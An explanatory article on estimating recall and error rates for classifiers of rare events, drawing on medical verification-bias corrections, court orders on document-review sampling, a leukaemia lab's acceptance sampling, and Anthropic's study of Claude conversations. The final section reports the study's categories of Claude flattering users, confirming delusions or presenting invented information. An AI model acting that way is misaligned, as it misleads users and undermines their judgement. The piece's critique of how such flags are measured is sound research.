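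*A strategy for validation of variables* (Liu, Bustamante and colleagues, 2021) uses the same formula but sets targets for precision and negative predictive value, the share of unflagged patients who are truly negative. The algorithm it tested searched US veterans' records for normal colonoscopies and flagged 45% of patients. In 100 reviews each of flagged and unflagged patients, both rates were 97%, which gives a recall of 96%. If an algorithm with the same two rates flagged only 3% of patients, its recall would be 50%, so a high negative predictive value does not ensure high recall when the target is rare.

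The free online calculator by Bhasin and colleagues takes the counts from the review and from the source population and returns corrected recall, specificity and accuracy. It gives no confidence intervals and doesn't support more complex stratified samples, though its makers mention both as possible additions. For the opioid rules it would return a recall of 84%, with no warning that one record largely determines the figure.

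The correction removes the bias on average, but each sample contains a whole number of missed cases. The next table shows what reviewers in the 10,000-patient example would calculate if they found exactly 90 cases among the 150 flagged patients. The intervals reflect only the uncertainty about missed cases.

| Missed cases found in 150 reviews | Chance | Unweighted recall | Corrected recall | 95% interval |
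|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 47% | 100% | 100% | 43% to 100% |
| 1 | 36% | 99% | 74% | 34% to 94% |
| 2 | 13% | 98% | 58% | 28% to 84% |
| 3 | 3% | 97% | 48% | 24% to 73% |

No row gives the true 79%, and nearly half of all samples would give 100%. Published studies have the same problem. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* describes a study of 435 women that reported a corrected recall of 100% for a self-collected swab test. The study had found no false negatives, and finding one would have lowered the figure to 70%. By contrast, a heart-scan study with 32 false negatives reported a recall of 65%. That figure would have been 68% with 25 false negatives or 62% with 40.

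### When the reviewed records are not a random sample

The Begg–Greenes correction assumes that, within each group, the reviewed patients resemble the unreviewed ones ("missing at random"). Drawing the records at random makes this true by design, but it may not hold in ordinary medical data, where doctors decide whom to test further.

*Verification Bias* (Alonzo, 2014) applies the correction to a study of stress echocardiography, an ultrasound test for coronary artery disease. Doctors had done the definitive test on 50 of the 80 patients with a positive ultrasound but on only 28 of the 407 with a negative one. The correction lowered recall from 74% to 24%.

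The 24% depends on the assumption that disease was as common among all 407 patients as among the 28, of whom 15 had it. Doctors probably chose many of those 28 because they still suspected disease, in which case the corrected figure is too low. Newman and Kohn (2020), in *Critical appraisal of studies of diagnostic test accuracy*, call this the most common situation. For instance, a newborn with little visible jaundice may get a blood test because an earlier test found antibodies that can cause severe jaundice.

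Alonzo also describes checking how much the result depends on the assumption by trying every possible number of cases among the untested patients. For the ultrasound study, recall could be anywhere from 10% to 83%. Newer methods, such as the resampling approach in *Partial verification bias correction using scaled inverse probability resampling* (Arifin and Yusof, 2025), still assume that the data are missing at random.

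### Strata formed from both classifiers

A team that can run both classifiers on every record can do better by dividing the records into four strata: those flagged by both classifiers, only the first, only the second, or neither. The rate of true cases often differs greatly between these strata. *Electronic Health Record–Based Phenotyping for Obsessive-Compulsive Disorder* compares diagnosis codes with a text-reading program at two hospital systems. Precision was 84% at one system and 91% at the other for patients flagged by both methods, and 71% and 51% for patients flagged only by the program.

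To extend the invented example, call the first classifier A and add a second one, B:

| Group | Patients | Cases | Reviews | Cases found on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both flag | 160 | 144 | 30 | 27 |
| Only A flags | 140 | 36 | 40 | 10 |
| Only B flags | 100 | 30 | 50 | 15 |
| Neither flags | 9,600 | 18.5 | 180 | 0.3 |

A's recall is still 79%, and B's is 174/228.5, or 76%. The 230 reviews of patients whom A didn't flag find about 15 of A's missed cases, whereas 230 reviews drawn at random from all 9,700 such patients would find about one. The standard error of A's estimated number of misses falls from 45 to 32, and almost all of the remaining error comes from the last group.

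For the opioid study, this design would have required running the language model on all 65,179 visits that the rules did not flag. Running it on a random 5,000 of them would take less computation. The model flagged one of the 101 such visits in the sample, so it might flag about 50 of the 5,000. The physicians could read all the flagged visits and a random sample of the rest.

Teams are often tempted to skip the last group because it contains so few cases. Whether they can depends on what they want to know:

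| Question | Both flag | Only one flags | Neither flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which classifier has the higher recall? | not needed | needed | not needed |
| What is the ratio of the two recalls? | needed | needed | not needed |
| What is each classifier's precision? | needed | needed | not needed |
| What is each classifier's recall? | needed | needed | needed |

Answering the first question requires only the disagreements because both recalls have the same denominator, the total number of cases. In *Comparing dichotomous screening tests*, Chock, Irwig and colleagues (1997) showed that researchers who don't check anyone negative on both tests can estimate the ratio of the tests' recalls, but not the recalls themselves. In the example, leaving out the last group would raise A's apparent recall to 180/210, or 86%, and B's to 83%, without changing their ratio.

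Disagreements alone may not show which classifier has the higher F1 score, because F1 also depends on precision. *When Disagreement Labels Do Not Identify F1 Rankings* (Fernández-Barrios, Pastor-López and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with ten items, four of them positive. The first classifier flags three items that the second doesn't, and one of those three is positive. Both flag another three items, and neither flags the remaining four. If the other three positives are among the items that neither flagged, the first classifier has an F1 of 0.20 and the second has 0. If they are the items that both flagged, the first has 0.80 and the second has 0.86.

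The researchers also compared 3,200 pairs of classifiers on batches of 500 items. They first labelled only the items on which the two classifiers disagreed, about 55 on average. In 79% of comparisons, this was enough to choose a classifier whose F1 score was guaranteed to be within 0.01 of the better one. To meet that standard in every comparison, they also labelled some items on which the classifiers agreed, which raised the average to about 75 labels. The guarantee covers only the batch itself and assumes that the labels are correct.

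We can't safely infer the number of cases in the last group from the other three. If A and B missed cases independently, the last group would have 36 × 30/144, or 7.5, cases. It has 18.5 in the example because classifiers tend to miss the same cases. In the opioid study, both the rules and the model missed evidence in notes from other health systems.

Cervical screening studies have handled this group in different ways. *Screening for Cervical Cancer Precursors With p16/Ki-67 Dual-Stained Cytology* reports recall for three tests, although only women with at least one positive result had the definitive examination. It assumes that almost no woman with three negative results has the disease. This is plausible with three tests, but even a small error in the assumption would matter. The study planned for about 25,500 women, of whom 0.8%, or roughly 200, would have the disease. If one in every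 thousand women with three negative results also had it, that would add as many as 25 cases to the 200.

*Effectiveness of VIA, Pap, and HPV DNA Testing*, a study in India, instead randomly selected some of the women with negative results for full examination. It formed eight strata from the possible combinations of three test results and weighted the examined women to represent all 2,331 participants.

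Day, Eldred-Evans and colleagues (2022), in *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures*, used the same eight-way division for prostate cancer screening, but had almost no data on the last group, the men who were negative on all three tests. One of these 221 men had a biopsy, because separate software had marked something on his scan. The biopsy found no significant cancer. The correction applied that result to the other 220 men and gave an estimated recall of 88% for MRI. If the biopsy had found significant cancer, the same formula would have counted all 221 men as cases and given a recall of about 7%. Day and colleagues recommend biopsies for a random share of men with negative results.

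## Courts and a leukaemia laboratory: checking what was marked negative

US courts and a leukaemia laboratory at the Mayo Clinic review a sample of the items marked negative, because a missed document can decide a lawsuit and a missed cancer can harm a patient. The courts want to know how much a search missed. The laboratory needs far fewer reviews because it only checks whether its last six months of negative results are good enough.

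### Two court orders on document searches

Before a US trial, each side can demand documents from the other, and lawyers call a document that fits such a demand "responsive". A large company may hold millions of emails, so its lawyers often use technology-assisted review, in which a program learns from the documents reviewers have already coded and keeps sending them the ones most likely to be responsive. When few responsive documents are turning up, the reviewers stop, and nobody reads the rest. The other side can't see what the company left out, and the company has little reason to look for missed documents. The 2018 *Order Establishing Production Protocol for Electronically Stored Information*, from a case against the drug company Mallinckrodt, remarks that lawyers would sometimes rather not know what a search missed.

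The best-known procedure for finding out comes from the Broiler Chicken case, in which buyers accused US poultry producers of conspiring to keep prices high. The case involved nearly 30 defendants, according to ACEDS's *TAR Protocol Rules the Roost*, an article from an association of specialists in electronic documents. The magistrate judge, Gilbert (2018), in *Order Regarding Search Methodology for Electronically Stored Information*, required any party that used such a program to check its finished review on 3,000 random documents:

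- 500 that the review had identified as responsive
- 500 that reviewers had coded non-responsive
- 2,000 that the program had ranked too low for anyone to read

A party whose reviewers had read everything would draw 500 and 2,500 documents instead. A lawyer who knows the case then codes the combined samples without seeing which group each document came from or how anyone coded it before.

To estimate recall, the party multiplies the size of each group by the share of its sample that the lawyer finds responsive. If this gives F responsive documents among those coded responsive, M among those coded non-responsive and U among those never read, then

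recall = F/(F + M + U)

This is the Begg–Greenes correction with the negatives split into two strata.

The *Validation Protocol Order* (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia, 2020), from an antitrust case known as Peanut Farmers, sorts documents into only two groups, those coded responsive and all the others. An expert reads 300 from the first group and enough from the second, up to 2,500, to estimate recall to within 3 percentage points. The next table applies the formula to two invented collections of a million documents.

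| | Many responsive documents | Few responsive documents |
|---|---|---|
| Coded responsive | 100,000 | 10,000 |
| Responsive in the sample of 300 | 270 | 270 |
| Estimated responsive documents found | 90,000 | 9,000 |
| Coded non-responsive | 900,000 | 990,000 |
| Responsive in the sample of 2,500 | 75 | 7 |
| Estimated responsive documents missed | 27,000 | 2,772 |
| Estimated recall | 90,000/117,000 (77%) | 9,000/11,772 (76%) |
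| Rough 95% range | 73% to 81% | 61% to 87% |

Neither estimate meets the 3-point margin, which would require sampling about 4,600 non-responsive documents in the first collection and about 52,000 in the second. The cap of 2,500 therefore sets the sample size for both. A sample within the cap can meet the target only when responsive documents are plentiful or the review has missed very few.

The Virginia procedure is also difficult to carry out, because the parties must choose the size of the second sample after the expert has finished the first, but must also mix the two samples so that the expert can't tell them apart. They could do both by mixing the 300 with an initial batch of non-responsive documents, then adding more batches if the margin is too wide.

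### The elusion rate in Deal Genius

Many parties run a simpler check, called an elusion test, on the discarded documents alone. The elusion rate is the share of discarded documents that are responsive, which equals one minus the negative predictive value.

In a patent dispute with O2COOL, Deal Genius searched its employees' email with keywords, then read a random sample of 2,397 documents from the discard pile of 590,706 and found two relevant ones. The elusion rate of 2/2,397, or 0.08%, implies about 490 missed documents in the pile, with an exact 95% interval of about 60 to 1,780. The court's special master, Favro (2023), put the number at about 530 in *Order Addressing the Parties' Dispute re Elusion Testing and Additional Search Terms*, because the pile had by then grown to 662,502.

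Recall can be low even when the elusion rate is only 0.08%, because it also depends on how many relevant documents the search found. The order does not give that total. If it was 2,000, recall was 2,000/2,490, or about 80%, with a range from 53% to 97%. If it was only 54, the number that Deal Genius produced in the round before the test, recall was about 10%.

Favro says the two sides may agree to stop searching if the elusion rate is below a benchmark such as 2%. In this case, a rate of 2% would have meant nearly 12,000 missed documents. Lawyers also tend to choose a sample size that gives a margin of error of 2 percentage points, which requires 1,000 to 2,400 documents. That margin is about 24 times the rate Deal Genius measured.

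After the test, O2COOL asked for one more search, which combined words about the product with two people's names. It returned 28 documents, all relevant, and none had been in the sample. Favro took this as a reason to doubt the elusion test. But each document had only a 0.4% chance of selection, so a sound random sample would miss all 28 about nine times in ten. The estimate of 490 already allowed for documents like these.

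Favro's decision was still sensible. Deal Genius had to review the results of a second search, which added 18 new documents, or 50 with their attachments and related emails. Finding 28 relevant ones by reading documents at random would have taken about 34,000 reviews on average.

### Documents that reviewers had wrongly rejected

A responsive document can also be lost after someone has read it, if the reviewer codes it non-responsive. An elusion test that covers only the unread documents can't detect this. ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution* (2026), by Douglas Forrest, illustrates the effect with an invented review that uses the Broiler Chicken sample sizes:

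| Group | Documents | Sampled | Responsive in the sample | Estimated responsive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coded responsive | 250,000 | 500 | 450 | 225,000 |
| Coded non-responsive | 750,000 | 500 | 200 | 300,000 |
| Never read | 4,000,000 | 2,000 | 40 | 80,000 |

A party that sampled only the unread documents would assume all 250,000 positive codings were correct and estimate recall at 250,000/330,000, or 76%. Sampling all three groups gives an estimate of 225,000/605,000, or 37%. Nearly all the difference comes from the 300,000 documents that reviewers wrongly rejected.

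Forrest, who advises plaintiffs, chose a very high error rate for these reviewers, with 40% of their rejections wrong. If 5% were wrong, recall would be 66%, still well below 76%. Neyman allocation would then divide the 2,500 reviews of negatives into about 565 rejected documents and 1,935 unread ones, close to the 500 and 2,000 in the Broiler Chicken order.

Real reviews have shown gaps nearly as large. *Comparison of Tools and Methods for Technology-Assisted Review* (O'Halloran, McManus and colleagues, 2024) studied document searches in an Irish lawsuit. In five comparisons that Forrest quotes, the elusion test gave recall estimates of 94%, 89%, 40%, 67% and 91%, while sampling all the groups gave 65%, 69%, 24%, 42% and 55%.

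The law firm Redgrave found a similar gap in 2026, using 45,004 documents from a public archive on opioid marketing. A team of 24 reviewers worked with a program that learned from their decisions. Their check of the unread documents found nothing responsive, which gave a recall estimate of 100%. An expert then read 1,000 random documents from the whole collection and judged 73 responsive. The team had found only 64% of those (95% interval roughly 53% to 74%). Cameron (2026) explains in *Gen AI TAR* that each wrong rejection also went back into the program as training data, so the program learned to repeat the reviewers' mistakes.

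Redgrave ran a language model on the same documents, and it found 88% of the responsive ones. It also raised more false alarms, with a precision of 29% against the team's 39%. *Results Are In* (Keeling, 2026), a summary by one of the study's authors on the website of the company that sells the model, gives elusion rates of 1% for the model and 3% for the team. Although these rates differ by only about two percentage points, the team missed about 26 of the 73 responsive documents and the model missed about nine.

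Some judges now require more than a sample of unread documents. In a case about insulin prices, Express Scripts wanted to leave out documents that had gone through its quality control. eDiscovery Today's *Informal Discovery Dispute as to TAR Implementation Resolved by Court* (2025) reports that a New Jersey magistrate judge instead ordered the Broiler Chicken procedure, with a sample from the full collection. A California court had already required samples of the same three groups in a case against Uber, according to Forrest.

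### How much the missed documents matter

Recall gives equal weight to every missed document, but one candid memo matters more to a lawsuit than a thousand copies of a newsletter. Gilbert therefore treats a recall of 70% to 80% as consistent with an adequate review but not as proof of one. The party must hand over every responsive document found in the check that it had not already produced, unless the document is legally privileged. The two sides then discuss whether these documents add anything new and important. If many such documents seem to remain, the party must continue its review and repeat the check. The Virginia court adopted the same approach.

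A small sample can easily miss crucial documents. In the invented collection with few responsive documents, the expert would have only seven missed documents from which to judge the other 2,765. If one missed document in 50 were crucial, those 2,765 would include about 55 crucial ones, but the chance of finding any among the seven would be only about 13%. A side that suspects a particular gap therefore does better to request a targeted search, as O2COOL did. The chicken and peanut procedures still give the other side some missed documents, whose names, dates and wording can suggest what to search for next.

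### Reviews by language models

Lawyers have begun to use language models that label documents by following written instructions. A note by the law firm Winston & Strawn, *Guardrails Before Greenlights* (2026), found no ruling declaring this a reasonable way to decide which documents are responsive. In *Artificial Intelligence in Document Review*, Ahmadia, Reff and colleagues (2026) argue that lawyers can defend it with the same sampling methods they use for older programs. Three of the five authors work for Relativity, which sells review software.

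They recommend checking a language model twice. Before the full review, lawyers test the instructions on about 1,000 random documents, so that if the model does badly, they can rewrite the instructions before paying for the full review. The second check comes at the end, because by then new documents may have arrived and people may have overruled some of the model's answers.

Ahmadia and colleagues acknowledge that a thousand documents may be too few if responsive ones are rare, but they still prefer a simple random sample of the whole collection in most cases. That works in their main example, where a quarter of the documents are responsive and 1,600 reviews find 400 of them. If only 2% were responsive, the same sample would find 32, and separate samples of flagged and unflagged documents would usually be better.

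Their own low-prevalence example combines two separate samples to estimate recall. A review flags 8,500 of 500,000 documents, and a sample of 1,500 from the other 491,500 contains ten responsive ones. The elusion rate is therefore 0.67%, which implies about 3,290 missed documents. An earlier sample had suggested about 10,000 responsive documents in all, so they estimate recall at 67%, with a range from 41% to 83%.

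That range treats the 10,000 as exact, although it was estimated from a sample. The formula in the court orders avoids this by also using a sample of the flagged documents. If 80% of the 8,500 were responsive, the review would have found 6,800. Recall would again be 67%, but the range would be about 54% to 80%. Reading a few hundred flagged documents would therefore narrow the range and remove the need to guess the total.

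Ahmadia and colleagues also suggest that, after a blind reading, reviewers reread every document where they disagreed with the original classification, this time with that classification visible. As in any review limited to disagreements, a change of mind can only raise the measured agreement. Redgrave's expert reread 151 documents that the model had flagged and he had rejected, along with the model's reasons, and changed ten of them to responsive. Cameron points out that nobody tested whether seeing the model's reasons could also have led the expert to reverse a positive decision. Ahmadia and colleagues propose logging every change, so a team can still report recall from the blind reading as its main figure.

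### Acceptance sampling in a leukaemia laboratory

After treatment for chronic lymphocytic leukaemia, a cancer of the white blood cells, laboratories look for the few cancer cells that may remain. A machine measures markers on about a million cells per sample, and as few as 20 abnormal cells can make the result positive. At the Mayo Clinic, a neural network classifies every cell, then a technologist checks and corrects the classifications. Seheult, Otteson and colleagues (2025) report in *Clinical Validation and Post-Implementation Performance Monitoring of a Neural Network-Assisted Approach* that this takes an average of 4.2 minutes per case, compared with 10.5 minutes without the network.

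Technologists can easily spot the network's false positives because they look closely at any cells it marks as cancerous. Missed cancer cells are harder to notice because they could be in any group the network marks as normal. The laboratory therefore has experts re-examine some of the cases it reported as negative after checks by both the network and the technologist.

The laboratory reports about 74 negative cases a month, or 444 in six months. Experts re-examine 14 of them each month, chosen at random, for a total of 84. If they find at most one wrong result among the 84, the six-month batch passes. If they find two or more, the laboratory investigates and may change its procedures or retrain the network. This is acceptance sampling, which factories use to decide whether to accept a batch of goods after inspecting part of it.

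The laboratory wants 95% confidence that at least 95% of its negative results are correct. Since 5% of 444 is 22.2, the standard is broken once 23 results are wrong. With exactly 23 wrong, the chance that 84 random cases include at most one of them is

[C(421, 84) + 23 × C(421, 83)] / C(444, 84)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The first term covers samples with no wrong results and comes to 0.7%. The second covers samples with exactly one and comes to 4.0%. A batch that just fails the standard would thus pass 4.7% of the time, which is within the 5% that the laboratory allows. (A sample of 83 would also have been enough, but 84 divides evenly into six months.)

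The next table shows how the plan treats better and worse batches. For comparison, the last column shows a stricter rule that allows no errors and needs only 53 reviews for about the same protection.

| Wrong results among 444 | Chance of passing with 84 reviews and one error allowed | Chance of passing with 53 reviews and no errors allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 2 (0.5%) | 96% | 78% |
| 5 (1.1%) | 76% | 53% |
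| 10 (2.3%) | 41% | 28% |
| 15 (3.4%) | 19% | 14% |
| 23 (5.2%) | 4.7% | 5.0% |

Both rules catch a bad batch equally well, but the actual rule, which requires 31 more reviews, leads to fewer needless investigations. A laboratory with five wrong results, well within its standard, would fail nearly half the time under the stricter rule and only a quarter of the time under the actual one.

In the first six months, from May to November 2024, the experts confirmed 83 of the 84 negative results and found one missed cancer, so the batch passed. One error in 84 gives an estimate of about five among the 444, with a 95% range from one to 26.

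The missed cancer's cells lacked CD5, a marker that this leukaemia normally carries. Over the same period, technologists had caught 13 positive cases that the network missed, and five of those also lacked CD5. The network had learned mainly from typical leukaemia, and these cases suggest that it is weak at recognising leukaemia without CD5. The laboratory also runs an automatic alarm for unusual samples, which went off for 26 of the 874 cases in those months, including four cancers without CD5. Re-examining every negative case that sets off the alarm would take few reviews and might find more of these misses than random selection does. The laboratory would have to treat those cases as a separate stratum to keep its random check valid.

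The experts had not taken part in the original analysis, but they could guess the original answer because the check includes only negative cases. Adding some positive cases, as the courts do, would prevent this.

About half of the laboratory's 874 cases were positive, so even 22 missed cancers, the most the standard allows, would leave recall at about 95%. With only 20 reported positives, the same 22 misses would cut recall to 48%.

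### Passing a review and estimating its recall

Lawyers could also use acceptance sampling to show that recall is high enough without estimating its value. Dimm (2017), in *Confirming Recall Adequacy With Unbiased Multi-Stage Acceptance Testing*, compares the two approaches. At a prevalence of 1%, estimating recall to within 5 percentage points requires reading about 40,000 randomly selected documents.

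The test that needs the smallest sample accepts a review if a random sample of discarded documents contains nothing responsive. Suppose a review with 70% recall should pass no more than 2.5% of the time. At 1% prevalence, such a review leaves an elusion rate of about 0.3%, so the sample must contain about 1,230 documents. This is far fewer than 40,000, but most good reviews would fail. Even a review with 90% recall would leave about one responsive document per thousand discarded, and a sample of 1,230 would probably include at least one of these.

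Dimm's alternative samples the whole collection in stages. Reviewers read random documents until they have found 25 responsive ones. The review passes if the party had already produced at least 24 of them and fails if the party had produced 14 or fewer. Otherwise reviewers continue to 50 responsive documents, where the review passes at 43 or more and fails at 32 or fewer. If the result is still undecided, they continue to 100, 200 and at most 400. These limits keep the overall chance of a wrong decision at 2.5% or less if true recall is below 70% or above 80%.

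| True recall | Chance of passing the test that allows no misses | Chance of passing Dimm's staged test | Average documents read in the staged test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 2.5% | at most 2.5% | 16,750 |
| 75% | 5% | about 50% | 27,210 |
| 80% | 9% | at least 97.5% | 18,260 |
| 90% | 29% | over 97.5% | 4,960 |
| 95% | 54% | over 97.5% | 3,410 |

These figures are for a prevalence of 1%. The staged test saves the most when recall is far above the standard, because the decision then comes early. Dimm also warns against repeating a test until it gives the desired result, since each attempt is another chance for a poor review to pass. A team that keeps rewriting a language model's instructions and testing them on new samples takes the same risk unless it plans for several attempts from the start.

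Sampling the whole collection also makes the result less sensitive to a reviewer's standards. If a reviewer of discarded documents calls one borderline document non-responsive, the test that allows no misses can change from fail to pass. In a sample of the whole collection, a stricter standard affects both the documents found and those missed.

An acceptance test requires everyone to agree beforehand on what is good enough. A laboratory can set that standard itself and apply it to every batch. Judges have been reluctant to set a fixed standard, because the right level depends on what is at stake and which documents are missing. eDiscovery Today reports that the magistrate judge in the insulin case accepted Express Scripts's aim of at least 70% recall and left the two sides to discuss the result. An estimate with its interval is more useful for that discussion than a pass alone.

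Pooling the results of regular acceptance tests can eventually give a good estimate of the error rate too. After two years, the laboratory will have re-examined 336 negative cases. If four of them turned out to be mislabelled, the same 1.2% as in the first batch, the 95% interval would be about 0.5% to 3.0%, compared with 0.2% to 6.4% from the first 84 cases. Pooling works only if the error rate has stayed roughly constant, so the laboratory would have to start again after retraining the network.

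## Anthropic's conversation study: validating flags rarer than one in a thousand

Anthropic, which develops the AI model Claude, searched users' conversations for signs that Claude might be undermining their judgement. Its search tool gives staff no access to the conversations themselves, so the researchers could not have an expert read a sample of them, as the courts and the leukaemia laboratory could. They had to check their classifier on other data instead.

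### From 1.5 million conversations to 1,140 severe flags

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1,499,397 randomly sampled conversations from one week in December 2025. They looked for conversations in which Claude might distort a user's beliefs about reality, make moral judgements for the user or take over personal decisions. They also rated four conditions that could make these problems more likely, such as emotional attachment to Claude.

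Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, first removed conversations unlikely to involve the problems being studied, such as requests for help with code, and those in which the user had malicious aims. This left 110,233 conversations, or 7.35% of the sample. Claude Opus 4.5, a larger model, then rated each as none, mild, moderate or severe on all seven scales. Of the three problems, distortion of reality was the most common at the severe level, at 0.076%, or about 1 in 1,300. The counts below are based on that rate and those in Anthropic's summary of the study, about 1 in 245 for moderate and 1 in 60 for mild.

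| Result for reality distortion | What Claude does | Conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Removed by the first filter | not rated | 1,389,164 |
| None | gives accurate information and admits uncertainty | about 78,000 |
| Mild | flatters the user or lets minor errors pass | about 25,000 |
| Moderate | supports questionable beliefs or gives biased information | about 6,100 |
| Severe | confirms delusions or presents invented information | about 1,140 |

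The sample is large enough that the 95% interval for the severe rate is narrow, from 0.072% to 0.080%. But the interval assumes every rating is correct, and moderate and severe cases can be hard to tell apart. Under the rating instructions, a conversation is moderate if Claude tells a user that a neighbour could well be spying through a clicking television, and severe if Claude spends more than 40 messages supporting a user's belief that their husband is poisoning them.

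### What the 96% agreement measures

The researchers validated the ratings on conversations that users had marked with a thumbs up or thumbs down. They ran early versions of the classifiers on these conversations, kept the English ones, and divided them into strata by predicted severity. Because severe cases are rare, they sampled extra conversations from the strata with severe predictions. One person then rated 50 conversations on all seven scales, giving 350 ratings.

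Opus 4.5 and the labeller gave the same level in 260 of the 350 ratings (74.3%) and were within one level of each other in 337 (96.3%), which Sharma and colleagues report as over 95%. They do not state how many of the 50 conversations the labeller rated severe, or how many of the model's severe ratings the labeller confirmed.

Agreement within one level is weak evidence about the accuracy of severe flags, because a "severe" from the model counts as agreement when the labeller chose "moderate". A program that rated every conversation "mild" would be within one level of every true "none", "mild" and "moderate". If the published severe rate is right, it would score over 99.9% on ordinary conversations without identifying any severe cases.

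Fifty conversations are also too few to measure a very low false-positive rate. If all 50 had been harmless and the model had flagged none of them as severe, the rule of three would give an upper limit of 6% on the false-positive rate, nearly 80 times the severe rate in the study.

The researchers had even less data for checking whether users had acted on distorted beliefs, which the model flagged in 0.048% of conversations. They refined the instructions until the model's answers matched their own on a handful of examples. They argue that a classifier prone to false positives would have produced many during this work, but they don't report how many detections they examined.

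### Could every flag be a false positive?

A reader of the study suspected, in an online forum, that false positives alone could exceed the low rate of severe flags. If the classifier wrongly flagged 0.1% of the 1.5 million conversations, there would be about 1,500 false flags, more than the 1,140 severe flags in the study. The false-positive rate must therefore be below 0.1%, but a rate of 0.07% would still account for nearly all the flags.

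The first filter weakens the objection, because only the 110,233 conversations that passed it could receive a severe rating. If Opus 4.5 wrongly flagged 0.1% of those, it would produce 110 false flags, about a tenth of the 1,140 flags. For all 1,140 to be false, it would have to misjudge about 1% of the conversations it rated. A 1% error rate is still plausible for a subjective rating of emotional conversations, and the validation results can't rule it out.

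Most false flags probably come from moderate conversations, the level just below severe. If the model rated one in ten of about 6,100 moderate conversations as severe, that alone would produce about 610 false flags, more than half the total. Each of these mistakes would still count as agreement within one level.

Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that their classifiers are imperfect and warn against treating the results as "high-precision estimates". Their finding that severe cases are rare is still fairly safe, since false positives would mean the true rate is even lower, though missed cases could raise it.

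### The Rogan–Gladen correction

The Rogan–Gladen correction subtracts the false-positive rate from the observed rate, then divides by sensitivity (recall) minus the false-positive rate. Pinterest could also apply it to its language model's labels. The next table applies the correction to the severe rate of 0.076%, assuming 80% sensitivity.

| False-positive rate, all conversations | Same rate among the 110,233 rated | False flags | Real cases among the 1,140 flags | Corrected severe rate |
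|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1,140 | 0.095% |
| 0.02% | 0.27% | 300 | 840 | 0.070% |
| 0.05% | 0.68% | 750 | 390 | 0.033% |
| 0.07% | 0.95% | 1,050 | 90 | 0.008% |
| 0.10% | 1.36% | 1,500 | impossible | −0.030% |

Raising the assumed false-positive rate from 0.05% to 0.07% cuts the corrected rate by more than three-quarters. At 0.1%, the corrected rate is negative, which means the assumed error rates can't have produced the observed result.

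*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* warns that the correction becomes unstable when its denominator is small. Here the denominator is close to 0.8, and the problem comes from subtracting one tiny number from another of nearly the same size.

Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, give the variance when the error rates themselves come from a validation study:

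[p(1 − p)/n + Se(1 − Se)θ²/m + Sp(1 − Sp)(1 − θ)²/r]/(Se + Sp − 1)²

Here p is the observed rate among n items, θ is the corrected rate, and Se and Sp are sensitivity and specificity (one minus the false-positive rate). The validation study has m truly positive items and r truly negative ones. For a rare event, θ² is almost zero, so the second term hardly matters. The third term usually dominates, and only checking more true negatives can reduce it, so Dobi and colleagues set Pinterest's validation budgets by the number of negatives.

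Edwards and colleagues give an example of the effect of a small r. In an East African survey, 12 of 225 pregnant participants (5.3%) tested positive on a rapid HIV test. A separate validation study had found one false positive among 32 people without HIV. The correction lowers the rate to 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points, and about 80% of the variance comes from those 32 people. The corrected rate would have been 5.7% if none of them had tested positive and −1.0% if two had.

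Anthropic would need to review far more than 32 negatives. If reviewers read 10,000 random conversations that were not severe and found that the model had wrongly flagged five, the estimated false-positive rate would be 0.05%, with a 95% interval from about 0.02% to 0.12%. Even if sensitivity were known to be 80%, the corrected severe rate could be anything from zero to about 0.07%.

### Which conversations to review

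Reading the flags themselves takes much less work. If 34% of the severe flags were correct, as in the table's row for 0.05%, reviewers could read a random sample of 300 flags and estimate the number of real cases among the 1,140 to within about 50. They would then sample the other groups for missed cases. The severity ratings can serve as strata, much like YouTube's score bands.

| Group to sample at random | Reviews | What the reviews could establish |
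|---|---|---|
| Rated severe | 300 | the share of correct flags, to within 5 percentage points |
| Rated moderate | 300 | at most about 60 severe cases, if reviewers find none |
| Rated mild | 600 | at most about 125, if reviewers find none |
| Rated none | 2,000 | at most about 120, if reviewers find none |
| Removed by the first filter | 3,700 | at most about 1,130, if reviewers find none |

Reviewing the sample of severe flags would settle the forum reader's objection. Even 30 reviews would be enough to test its extreme form, that all the flags are false. If reviewers confirmed 15 of the 30, the 95% interval for the share of correct flags would be 33% to 67%, which would rule that out.

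The moderate ratings come next, because errors in the severe and moderate groups can cancel out. If 20% of severe flags should have been moderate and 4% of moderate ratings should have been severe, correcting them would move about 230 conversations down to moderate and 245 up to severe. The published severe rate would then be almost exactly right even though one in five severe flags was wrong.

The conversations removed by the first filter are the hardest to check. If reviewers read 3,700 of them and found no severe cases, they could conclude only that the filter had removed no more severe cases than the model flagged. To lower that upper limit to a tenth of the flagged number, they would have to read about 36,600 and still find none.

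Sharma and colleagues tested the filter by running it and the full classifiers on 5,000 feedback conversations. The filter removed 11.7% of the conversations that the full classifiers rated moderate or severe for at least one of the three problems. This test needs no human readers, so Anthropic could repeat it on 100,000 random conversations from ordinary use. It can't reveal cases that both the filter and the full classifiers miss, so the human sample is still necessary.

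At least some of the conversations also need a second labeller. The original validation used only one, so nobody can tell how often two careful people would disagree about what counts as severe.

### What privacy rules allow

The plan requires people to read about 6,900 conversations, many of them about delusions, illness or failing relationships. Anthropic's tool, called Clio at the time of the study, does not allow this. Anthropic states that the tool gives employees no access to raw conversations and reports only patterns shared by a minimum number of users. The researchers could read feedback conversations because users who click thumbs up or down share the full text with the company.

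These safeguards appear to protect users well. In 2026 Anthropic let three outside research groups study Claude conversations through the same tool, and privacy specialists at Imperial College London spent two weeks trying to identify users from the results. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026), they could not identify anyone. But Anthropic (2026) concedes that errors in the ratings are hard to catch because nobody can read the conversations.

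The researchers found one kind of false positive by reading summaries of similar conversations. The scale for treating Claude as an authority also flagged users who did the opposite and demanded that Claude call them "Master". This was the second most common pattern among 539 flagged conversations that the researchers grouped by role. Such summaries can reveal a frequent mistake, but they don't show what share of flags are correct. Anthropic also warns in its appendix that the summaries sometimes "assume the worst", partly because the instructions for writing them put a priority on describing harm clearly. An alarming summary is therefore weak evidence that the conversations it covers were rightly rated as severe.

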